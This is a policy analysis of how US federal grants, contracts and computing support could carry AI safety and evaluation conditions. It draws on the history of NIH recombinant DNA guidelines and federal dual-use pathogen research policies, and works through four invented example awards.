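# Safety and evaluation requirements as a condition of federal funding for AI model development

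## How federal money pays for AI models and what can be attached to it

The United States government pays for some AI model development. Its agencies give grants to universities and non-profit institutes, sign development agreements with AI companies, buy finished models, and provide free time on supercomputers. Each recipient accepts a document setting out the terms, which can include funding conditions, meaning requirements the recipient accepts in exchange for federal money or resources. For example, an agency can require the recipient to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to report accidents. Unlike regulation, these conditions don't apply to a laboratory that turns the money down.

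Federal agencies have attached safety and security conditions to funding in other fields for decades. Universities that take federal money for genetic engineering accept biosafety rules, and defence suppliers accept cybersecurity clauses. Safety conditions written for AI models are still rare, and the federal sums involved are small compared with what private companies spend. The type of funding agreement strongly affects what an agency can require and how late it can impose a requirement.

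### Grants, contracts and the agreements in between

In 1977, Congress distinguished procurement contracts from grants and cooperative agreements by the principal purpose of the deal. Under the U.S. Code, an agency must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government". It must use a grant or cooperative agreement when it mainly wants to support a public purpose authorised by statute. An agency is supporting research when it pays a university to study how language models fail, but buying a service when it pays the university to test a chatbot that the agency's staff will use.

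A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that the agency takes a substantial part in the work. According to the Department of Energy's guide for applicants, *Grants/Contracts Differences*, the usual signs are that a federal employee actively guides or joins the research, or decides how to divide resources between sub-projects. Normal oversight does not count. So an agency can ask for a test report under a grant, but if its own scientists will help design and run the tests, a cooperative agreement is probably the right form.

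According to the guide, a grantee must make its best efforts while a contractor must deliver what it agreed to, and agencies cannot use grants for classified work. A grant therefore cannot require a test built on classified weapons knowledge unless the government runs that part separately. The Department of Energy also cautions that requirements can turn a grant into a contract. An agency risks this when it uses a research grant to require test results for its own purchasing decisions.

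The clearest current example of public funding for AI models is a cooperative agreement between the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. NSF is putting $75 million into the project, and the chip company Nvidia is adding $77 million. Ai2 will build open models, trained on scientific data and literature, that researchers can download and modify. The agreement runs from August 2025 to July 2030, according to NSF's award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*. Work is well under way, and the news on Ai2's project page, also titled *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, includes a model called MolmoPoint from March 2026.

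For grants, the closest current example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) announces the first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes twelve larger awards, added in October and worth $159 million in total. The University of California San Diego will use one to enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold for training models, and the University of Washington will use another to build AI tools for designing enzymes.

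The department did not name the legal instrument in either announcement. University research of this kind normally runs on grants or cooperative agreements. Contractors operate most of the national laboratories for the department and normally receive research money through their operating contracts. A safety requirement for the whole programme would therefore probably need at least two versions, an award term (a condition written into a grant or cooperative agreement) for the universities and a contract clause for the laboratories.

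Purchase contracts mostly apply to models that already exist. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the main civilian purchasing schedules, announced a deal to supply Claude Gov, a government version of Anthropic's model, to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the deal among the undisputed facts. A clause in such a deal can govern what the company delivers and how it supports the product, but it comes too late to affect the original training run.

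The defence department's deals with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use a fourth form, the "other transaction". This is a flexible agreement outside most grant and procurement rules, and the department uses it heavily for prototypes. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement of this type, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes and fine-tune them (train them further) on defence data. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Google and xAI received awards of the same size and that OpenAI had received a similar one a month earlier. If the department takes up every option, the four awards will total $800 million. Few standard clauses apply to other transactions automatically, so a safety term will usually be included only if someone negotiates it.

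The last arrangement is the cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or facilities, but no cash, to joint work with a company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has similar agreements with AI companies, which cover testing and research but not building the models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI let government evaluators examine models before release. A spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements as memoranda of understanding, a looser form of agreement.

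### Support in kind

For an academic team, computing time can be worth more than cash. The National AI Research Resource, which NSF leads, began as a pilot in January 2024 and connects researchers with computing, data and models from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. By NSF's count, it has supported over 800 research projects. The pilot is now becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a $35 million, five-year cooperative agreement with the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the resource's operations centre. Researchers who receive time on such a system accept terms of use, which could include a safety condition.

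The government also supports AI development with data, computing and land. Bruch (2026) reports a $24.5 million NSF agreement to build a national platform that makes scientific data easier to find and use with AI. Genesis Mission teams receive access to AI models, agent software and the national laboratories' supercomputers on top of their awards. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centres. Any conditions on using that land would go in the lease.

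Companies sometimes give resources to the government rather than receive them. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium. The government can set terms for the scientists who use those credits but has much less leverage over the companies that donate them.

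### From statute to subrecipient

A condition usually starts when Congress passes a statute or the President signs an executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets government-wide rules for grants and purchasing, turns the statute or order into guidance, and each agency then writes its own policy. Programme staff put the requirement into the funding notice or solicitation, then into the signed award, and the recipient passes it on to its partners.

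In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring that AI models the government buys be truthful and ideologically neutral. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the Office of Management and Budget had until 20 November 2025 to issue guidance, and that agencies then had to make sure their contracts for large language models complied. GAO found 94 government-wide AI requirements in force or pending in July 2025. Those it summarises are duties of federal agencies, so a requirement affects a company only when an agency includes it in a contract.

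Federal requirements for AI have often not carried through to grants. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed agencies to adopt responsible practices, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* points out that the policies implementing it exempted grant spending. That left 26 grantmaking agencies to write their own rules, and few did. In the programmes the federation reviewed, only a handful of funding notices set any standard for AI quality. The federation recommends that agencies spell out AI restrictions in the notice and not merely refer to them. That seems right, because applicants use the notice to plan their budgets and choose their partners.

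The funding notice also comes well before the work begins. NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the notice for the research resource's operations centre, on 2 September 2025, with full proposals due the following February. The San Diego centre announced its award on 1 September 2026. An agency that wanted applicants to plan for a safety term therefore had to draft it about a year before the work began, and AI can change a lot in that time.

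The last organisation to receive the money is the subrecipient, which gets its share from the main recipient. The funding for Ai2's project also supports teams at four universities, in Washington, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. An NSF requirement that Ai2 keep an unreleased model's parameters secure would do little good if a partner university held a copy under an agreement that didn't include the requirement. Lawyers call the duty to pass a condition on to subrecipients "flow-down", and the award has to state which conditions flow down and how far.

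### Changing the terms after signature

The last easy time for an agency to add a condition is after it selects a project and before it signs the award, because a team that has won the competition but not yet received the money will agree to a lot. When the Department of Energy announced its first Genesis Mission projects, it noted that selection did not commit it to fund them and that it could end negotiations for any reason.

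Once a funding agreement is signed, it binds both sides, and in general neither can change it alone. For grants, at least, getting consent and covering the cost of new requirements are harder than the paperwork. The Department of Energy describes grants as easy to amend, while changes to contracts must meet strict standards. A recipient that did not budget for testing has to take the money from its research or ask for more. A grantee may also leave, since it can end the award at any time.

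Funding an award in instalments gives the agency back some leverage. By June 2026 NSF had obligated, or legally committed, about $18.1 million of the $75 million for Ai2. The agency can propose a new safety term when the next instalment is due. It can also require in the original award that the recipient follow a named testing standard as the agency updates it, though a recipient may fairly ask how much it is agreeing to in advance.

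The defence department's dispute with Anthropic shows how badly a change of terms can go. The government wanted the company to drop safety limits, but the difficulty would be much the same if it wanted a company to add them. In autumn 2025, while the two discussed a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

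Neither side could make the other accept its wording, and the relationship broke down. On 27 February the President told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (the administration has renamed the defence department). In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the government's measures unlawful, but accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion under a different statute, and Anthropic has asked that court to rehear the case. The department has been replacing Anthropic's product and was about two-thirds of the way through by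 June, according to MeriTalk.

### Four invented awards and five kinds of requirement

The four awards below are invented, because real awards differ in too many ways at once to make good test cases. Their sizes are realistic. Award C matches the ceiling of the 2025 defence agreements, and award B is a little smaller than NSF's data platform agreement.

| Invented award | Instrument | Value | Work |
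|---|---|---|---|
| A | University grant | $600,000 | Interpretability research, the study of how a model computes its answers |
| B | Cooperative agreement | $20 million | Training an open-weight biological model, whose parameters anyone can download |
| C | Defence agreement with a frontier lab | $200 million | Adapting an existing model for military use |
| D | Supercomputer time | $30 million in computing | Training an open general-purpose model |

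An agency could attach five kinds of safety requirement to them, and they call for quite different things from the recipient.

A funding condition can ban an activity outright. In hypothetical award B, the agency might prohibit training on the genomes of viruses that infect humans. A ban takes little effort to write and is fairly easy to understand, but its drafters have to know the danger in advance, and a loose definition will also prohibit harmless work.

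An award can require prior review, in which a committee or an agency official must approve a plan before the recipient spends money on the risky part of the work. This suits hypothetical awards B and D, where one large training run uses most of the resources and stopping it halfway would waste them. But the reviewers see only a plan, and nobody can yet measure what the finished model will do.

Evaluations fill that gap with structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The recipient of hypothetical award D might have to measure, before release, how much its model helps someone plan a cyberattack. A testing requirement alone doesn't oblige the recipient to act on the result, so the award must also state what score delays the release and who decides. Testing before release is especially important for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall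 the copies that people have already downloaded.

Reporting means telling the agency about test results, security breaches or unexpected behaviour. It is the least demanding of the five, and perhaps the only one besides a narrow ban that makes sense for invented award A, since that award's small team may not train a new model. A report doesn't stop anything by itself, so the agency also needs someone who can understand it and some power to respond.

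Under an access condition, the recipient lets a government body or an independent group examine the model, sometimes with safeguards switched off or with a view of its internal workings, so the recipient no longer judges the model alone. For open models such as those in invented awards B and D, access matters mainly before release, since anyone can run tests afterwards. For invented award C it matters throughout, because the adapted model may never leave defence networks and outsiders would otherwise be unable to examine it. The large labs already give CAISI early access under the agreements that Axios describes. Writing the same access into invented award C would make it a term of a $200 million agreement and extend it to the military version of the model.

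## Deciding whether to bind the project or the whole institution

Before an agency writes these requirements, it has to decide how much of the recipient's work they should cover. Suppose one team at a university has a federal grant to train a model on virus genomes, and another team there is training a similar model with a foundation's money. A condition on the project covers only the federally funded team, while a condition on the institution covers both because it applies to all work of that kind, whoever funds it. The widest condition covers everything the recipient does, which for a company would include commercial products that no agency paid for.

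Genetic engineering offers the longest record to learn from. Federal funding conditions first covered individual projects and later whole institutions, and at least one city imposed rules on the companies those conditions didn't cover.

### How the NIH Guidelines reach private money

In 1973 scientists began to worry that joining DNA from different organisms might turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended postponing some experiments, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, proposed matching laboratory containment to the risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, turned the proposal into guidelines in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the first version bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies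 then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded.

The current version, from NIH (2024), goes much further. If an institution receives an NIH grant of any size for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together or made chemically), it must ensure that all such research it conducts or sponsors follows the guidelines, "irrespective of the source of funding". A university with a single NIH grant for engineering yeast must therefore apply the guidelines to a gene-splicing project that a drug company funds in another building. An NIH grant for a survey of sleep habits does not trigger this requirement.

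This works because the institution, not just the scientist, accepts the award. NIH doesn't need authority over the drug company because it makes its own funding conditional on the university's promise about what happens in the university's laboratories. The wide scope also makes practical sense, since an escaped virus is equally dangerous whoever funded the research, and a university with two sets of safety rules would have to track which funder paid for each piece of equipment.

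The NIH guidelines are narrower abroad, where they mostly cover only the research that NIH funds. But if an institution develops a genetically engineered product with NIH money and later sponsors or joins a trial of it in people, the guidelines cover that trial even if someone else pays for it. Merely supplying the product to another group's trial doesn't bring that trial under the guidelines. An AI funding condition could similarly cover a recipient's later projects that use a federally funded model.

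Every covered institution must set up an institutional biosafety committee, which does most of the daily work. The committee needs at least five members with enough combined expertise to judge the research. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community, as a local health official might. NIH approves the membership. Members can't review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in.

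A scientist planning an experiment assesses the risk and proposes a containment level. The committee then assesses the risk itself and checks the facilities, the procedures and the training of the staff. A few kinds of experiment also need NIH's approval, but many need only the committee's approval. Some lower-risk work can begin as soon as the scientist notifies the committee, and a long list of routine work is exempt. Once research is under way, the committee reviews it periodically, and the institution must report significant accidents or violations to NIH within 30 days.

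If an NIH-funded project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding, along with NIH funding for other recombinant research at the institution. It can also require its prior approval for all recombinant projects there. If a privately funded project breaks the rules, NIH can still cut its own funding for other recombinant research at the institution. That gives a university a strong reason to supervise laboratories that NIH doesn't fund.

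### Whether the committees work

Good evidence on whether committees catch dangerous work is scarce. The best-known outside survey dates from 2004, when the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group concerned with biological weapons, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. It reported that many produced little or nothing and that some seemed hardly to meet. The group was campaigning for tighter control, and poor minutes don't prove poor safety. Still, if the survey was even roughly right, an institution could satisfy the rule for years with a committee that did very little.

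The alternative, central review, also caused problems. Fredrickson, who was NIH director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that molecular biologists at first rejected nearly all control by their own institutions and preferred to have NIH staff interpret the rules. This caused delays, and scientists particularly resented needing NIH's approval for every change to a project already under way. The revision that took effect in January 1979 began to return responsibility to the institutions. An agency with a handful of AI specialists would probably run into the same delays sooner, because a team can change its training plan several times in a month.

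### Signing for the whole institution

Research on human subjects is handled differently. An institution that wants federal money for such research signs a single assurance, a written promise to the Department of Health and Human Services to follow the federal ethics rules known as the Common Rule. The promise has to cover only the institution's federally supported studies, though Food and Drug Administration rules separately cover drug and device trials. For years institutions could volunteer to extend the promise to all their research on human subjects. In 2015 the government proposed to cover all clinical trials at institutions with federal funding for human research, whoever paid for the trial, but it dropped the idea from the final rule in 2017.

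The penalty for breaking the promise can affect much more research than the promise appears to cover. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The following month the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all of Hopkins's federally funded research on people, including studies unrelated to asthma, except where stopping would harm patients. Within days the office accepted a corrective plan and lifted the suspension, though many studies had to go through review again before restarting.

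Few penalties get a university president's attention faster than suspending the institution's research. But the suspension also stopped the work of researchers who had done nothing wrong, and an agency can't keep a major hospital's research closed for long. For AI, it might be more useful to threaten to suspend only the institution's other work of the same type, as the NIH Guidelines allow.

NIH now wants to extend the assurance to biosafety. NIH (2025) announced a general overhaul in September 2025, and the draft policy followed on 19 August 2026. Under the draft (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026), any NIH funding would trigger the rules, so the sleep survey would now trigger them. The rules would cover biomedical laboratory research on natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms. No covered research could go ahead until NIH had approved the institution's assurance, which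 would last up to four years.

In exchange, the draft reduces the requirements for safer work. According to a table of the changes from NIH (2026), a single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments, whereas the current guidelines forbid approval by one member. Institutions would have to post incident reports online, and NIH wants standard templates to make reports and minutes consistent. The draft also creates a national centre to which institutions could report near misses in confidence. NIH would not use those reports in enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. An AI funding programme should consider copying this protection, since a laboratory that fears losing its grant has a strong reason not to report a near miss.

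Comments closed on 19 October. In June, NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026, but it doesn't seem to have been published by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication and apply to both existing and new awards.

### The argument over who paid

A 2022 dispute at Boston University shows what can go wrong when a duty depends on the funding of a particular experiment. That October, researchers there posted a paper describing a hybrid coronavirus, made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain. In one experiment, the hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, compared with 100% for the early strain and none for Omicron.

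The paper acknowledged grants from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH. An official there said that the university had not told the institute about the experiment, and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it first. The university answered that it had no duty to tell the institute, because it had paid for the experiment itself and the federal grants had only helped to develop tools and techniques that the laboratory used. It added that its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work.

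The NIH Guidelines covered the experiment regardless of who paid for it, so the biosafety committee should have reviewed it in either case. The dispute was over the further duties attached to particular grants, including screening under the federal policy on risky pathogen research. Each side had some basis for its position, since federal money had paid for some of the laboratory's tools, while the university said it had funded the experiment with its own money.

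This argument would arise constantly with AI projects. A new model may reuse code from one grant, a dataset from another and the parameters of an older model, while the staff are paid from several sources and the final training run uses a company's donated computers. If a condition covers only "the funded project", a team that dislikes it can charge the sensitive run to a different account, and even a team acting in good faith may not know whether the condition applies.

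### Companies without federal money

An institution-wide condition still does not cover an institution that takes no federal money. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1978 that researchers could avoid the NIH Guidelines by accepting private funding, and that companies could do recombinant DNA experiments with no imposed safeguards. A committee of federal agencies had concluded in May 1977 that covering all such research would require a statute.

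Fredrickson counts twelve bills to regulate DNA research in the Congress of 1977 and 1978. Two major ones, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through their committees, but neither reached the floor. A milder bill, S. 2234, also failed in 1980. It would only have required laboratories not covered by the guidelines to notify the health department of their work. Scientists had lobbied hard against the early bills, some of which carried heavy penalties. Johnson writes that by 1982 many people also believed the earlier estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

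Most companies complied anyway. NIH made this easier by adding procedures to protect trade secrets and by letting members of a company's biosafety committee review projects they had a financial interest in, as long as they didn't work on those projects. But compliance also became cheaper in 1981, when NIH exempted experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. AI companies may not see their costs fall in the same way. If models turn out to be more dangerous than expected, tests and security measures will cost more each year, and companies will find it harder to keep a voluntary promise.

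In February 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, voted 9 to 0 to require all recombinant DNA experiments in the city to follow the NIH Guidelines and some local additions. Congress would not make the Guidelines binding on all such experiments nationally. The city's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also banned the most hazardous experiments. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory.

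The company Biogen then announced plans for a plant in the city, and in 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial work. According to The Harvard Crimson, the main target was private firms, which would have to share the cost of the enforcement staff. Biogen had said it would be happy to follow the NIH Guidelines. The City of Cambridge's later *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) required annual permits and inspections, and provided that if NIH ever abolished its guidelines, the last version would stay in force in Cambridge.

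The ordinance did not drive the firms away. Lipson and Chalfen (2000), in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*, counted more than 40 firms doing recombinant DNA work in the city. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler calls the companies' decision to accommodate regulation "remarkable". Harvard and MIT strongly attracted companies, so the ordinance may have contributed little to the boom, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

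Cambridge could bind Biogen because it was passing a law rather than offering a grant. NIH contributed a tested set of rules that a city could adopt instead of writing its own. Federal conditions on AI funding could be useful in the same way, even if the leading companies never accept them, though this may take a long time. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that federal policy still generally didn't cover privately funded life-science research, apart from work with certain listed dangerous agents and toxins.

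### Choosing a scope for the four invented awards

The same requirement covers very different amounts of work depending on the scope.

| Invented award | Project only | Similar work at the institution | Everything the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $600,000 university grant | One interpretability study | All interpretability research at the university | All research at the university |
| B: $20 million cooperative agreement | The funded biological model | Every biological model the recipient trains | All its computing and laboratory work |
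| C: $200 million defence agreement | The military version of the model | Every general-purpose model the company trains | All its models, products and internal operations |
| D: $30 million in computing | The model trained on the federal machine | Every general-purpose model the recipient trains | All its AI work |

For invented award A, binding only the project is enough. An institution-wide rule would make the university review dozens of unrelated studies, many of them by students, for a $600,000 award, and the university might reasonably return the money. NIH can set a low trigger for institution-wide rules because a research university that refused them would lose far more than one grant. An agency that funds only a little AI research lacks that leverage. A narrow scope also carries little risk here, since the team may never train a new model.

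Invented award B is the best case for binding the institution, because the dangerous part of the work is easy to repeat. With the data and code, the same team could train a second model on private money and release it untested. A condition covering every model that the recipient trains on pathogen data would prevent that and avoid a dispute like Boston University's over who paid. The condition should not extend to all biological models, because it would then cover tools for designing industrial enzymes.

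The recipient of invented award B may already have a biosafety committee, and the NIH Guidelines don't prohibit an institution from giving that committee extra duties. The committee would need new members who understand model training. NIH's draft policy wouldn't be enough by itself, because it covers work in containment laboratories and models are trained on computers.

Invented award C is a harder case. If the condition covers only the military version, it misses the base model, which the company trained earlier with its own money and which supplies most of the military version's abilities. If the condition also covers "similar work", it applies to nearly all of a frontier lab's business. The company would be accepting federal terms on all its main products in return for one agreement, and it could decline. It might also put the defence work in a subsidiary and argue that only the subsidiary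 had signed.

A condition that covers the military version and the base model underneath it seems the best compromise. The company would have to share test results for the base model and report serious problems it later finds there, but the condition would not cover its other models. The defence department has a direct interest in both the military version and the base model, so the company would find it difficult to call the condition irrelevant. Binding everything the company does would cover more, including a dangerous model that it never offers to the government. But it would also raise the most serious legal doubts, and the department would have to be willing to lose the supplier.

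For invented award D, the condition should apply to the model wherever it is trained, not only to work on the federal supercomputer. Otherwise, the recipient could do the expensive early training there and then move the model to rented computers for the last stage, which may be where it acquires the abilities that most need testing. The award could cover any model that the recipient derives from the federally supported run, as the NIH Guidelines continue to cover some engineered materials in later trials. The condition would then apply to later versions made by the recipient or by any partner that accepts the same terms, but not to those made by a stranger who downloads the released model and retrains it.

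## Defining which research and which models are covered

A condition that covers "similar work" at an institution needs to define "similar". If the definition is too broad, committees spend their time on harmless projects, but a narrow one can let a dangerous project go ahead without review. The federal government has issued five policies on this problem in the life sciences since 2012 and still hasn't settled on a method.

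### From lists to case-by-case review

The policies cover dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. They also cover some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that "gain of function" also includes much research that isn't high risk, so the term is a poor definition by itself.

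In two of the best-known examples, both published in 2012, researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reviewed the literature on experiments of this kind. It found broad agreement that they can be dangerous if a modified pathogen escapes or is stolen, but disagreement about whether the work had led directly to any vaccine or treatment.

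*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular reviews of federal research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) gave research institutions their own duties from September 2015. Under these policies, a project needed closer review if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and was likely to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. According to Dartmouth's *Institutional Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)*, the 2014 policy covered an institution's work with the 15 agents even when the government didn't fund that work, provided the institution received federal life-science funding.

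Lists are easy to apply, since a scientist can look up whether anthrax is on one. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, said the clear criteria made the policy easier to carry out. But the list of 15 agents didn't include any coronaviruses, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people a decade earlier.

In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. A 2017 framework replaced the pause with a review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The review covered proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, so coverage depended more on what the experiment was expected to produce than on which virus it started with.

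*Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the department's preparedness agency, ASPR, describes the only four projects the review group considered, all of which had already passed scientific review. In 2018 the funding agency referred two projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and the group accepted both with changes. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the group found their risky parts unacceptable as proposed. The 2019 project went ahead without those parts, but the 2024 project received no funding. The three projects whose titles are public all concerned influenza.

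Four projects in about seven years could mean that such work is rare, or that funding staff often failed to recognise it. The vague trigger probably made it harder to recognise. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* reports that in 2023 GAO told HHS to write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated". According to GAO, HHS still hadn't done so by December 2025.

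The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) used both lists and judgement to define the research it covered. Category 1 had a much longer list of agents, nine experimental outcomes and a final assessment of whether someone could misuse the results with little or no modification. Category 2 covered work likely to produce an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, and the funding department had to review that work. The policy also gave examples of work that would normally fall outside Category 2, such as producing vaccines or collecting virus samples without altering them.

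The 2024 policy finally defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". This excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely, though it still left a lot of room for interpretation. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) report in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals but complained of unclear terms and missing federal guidance, and one said that people who had to carry it out "literally don't know how to apply this". The organisers invited the participants, so the group may not be typical, but many of them would have had to apply the policy.

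Institutions spent a year preparing for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but they never had to comply with it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service reported at the time. The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late.

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, describes itself as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It drops the list of agents but keeps a list of seven outcomes:

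1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or making a vaccine less effective against it
3. making the agent resist drugs or other protective measures, or evade detection
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

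Wright State University's summary of the earlier rules lists nearly the same items. One difference is that the earlier item on immunity made an exception for work with a clinical or agricultural justification, and the new one does not. The new rules instead include a footnote instructing reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm.

The definition of a biological agent now covers almost any microbe, or component of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. A virus that infects only bacteria seems to qualify, so changing which bacteria it attacks would produce the fifth outcome. Such work still falls outside the policy, which covers only research that also "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or heavy trade losses for farmers.

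Research that passes both tests is either "dangerous" or "potential" gain-of-function research. It is dangerous if it seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, and it can never receive federal funding. It is potential if it "could potentially" result in one of those outcomes, and an agency can fund it after an independent review body confirms that it isn't dangerous.

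The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", but it does define "the potential" to produce an outcome, reusing the 2024 test of a non-trivial likelihood almost word for word. If experts see a 10% chance that an experiment will make a virus more transmissible, the experiment needs review, because 10% is surely non-trivial. Whether 10% is also a substantial risk, which would rule out funding, depends on who sits on the review body.

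The text also appears to contradict itself. It allows potential research to go ahead under an approved risk mitigation plan, but its definitions section states that such a plan is not a way to allow potential research. The drafters presumably meant that the plan must change the experiment enough to take it out of the category, though a university lawyer might reasonably want the text to state this explicitly.

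Under the U.S. government's procedure, scientists must first state in writing whether their proposal is dangerous or potential gain-of-function research. If it may be, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps analyse its risks and benefits. The new review body, which serves all the funding agencies, then aims to make a recommendation within 90 days. It can also audit a sample of the proposals for which scientists answered no. Scientists must keep checking their work after the award, and if it may have become dangerous, they must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

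Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to give institutions guidance on this. None seems to have appeared by early December. The policy separately gives agency heads 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance for their departments, so some agencies may be aiming for the later date. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potentially dangerous projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the hold in early September. NIH first suspended such projects in June 2025, so some researchers have probably waited about a year and a half to learn whether their work is allowed.

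### Are vague rules better than outdated ones?

Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the new wording. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long advocated stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall says in the same article that it seemed intended to discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories could stop work the country needs to respond to outbreaks.

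ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the policy as turning several complex and subjective policies into "a single, clear standard". The standard is single, but it is hard to call clear while nobody has defined the line between research that needs review and research that can't be funded at all.

Still, a risk-based approach can cover organisms that no list of known pathogens would include. The 2026 policy, for example, covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules. They could be very dangerous because immune systems might not recognise them. But the policy names them in a footnote, evidently because the drafters didn't trust the general definition to make their inclusion obvious.

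A general test with a list of examples that officials can update seems better than either method alone. The 2024 policy came close to this by putting its lists in separate guidance, which officials could revise every two years without changing the policy itself. Two years is too long for AI, so an agency would probably need to review its examples at least every six months.

### Work done only on a computer

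The 2026 policy's most important provision for AI models exempts purely computational research, which "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The exemption covers developing models and using them "to design novel forms of biological agents". If a team then proposes to make one of its designs in a laboratory, and the result would be dangerous or potential gain-of-function research, the policy applies.

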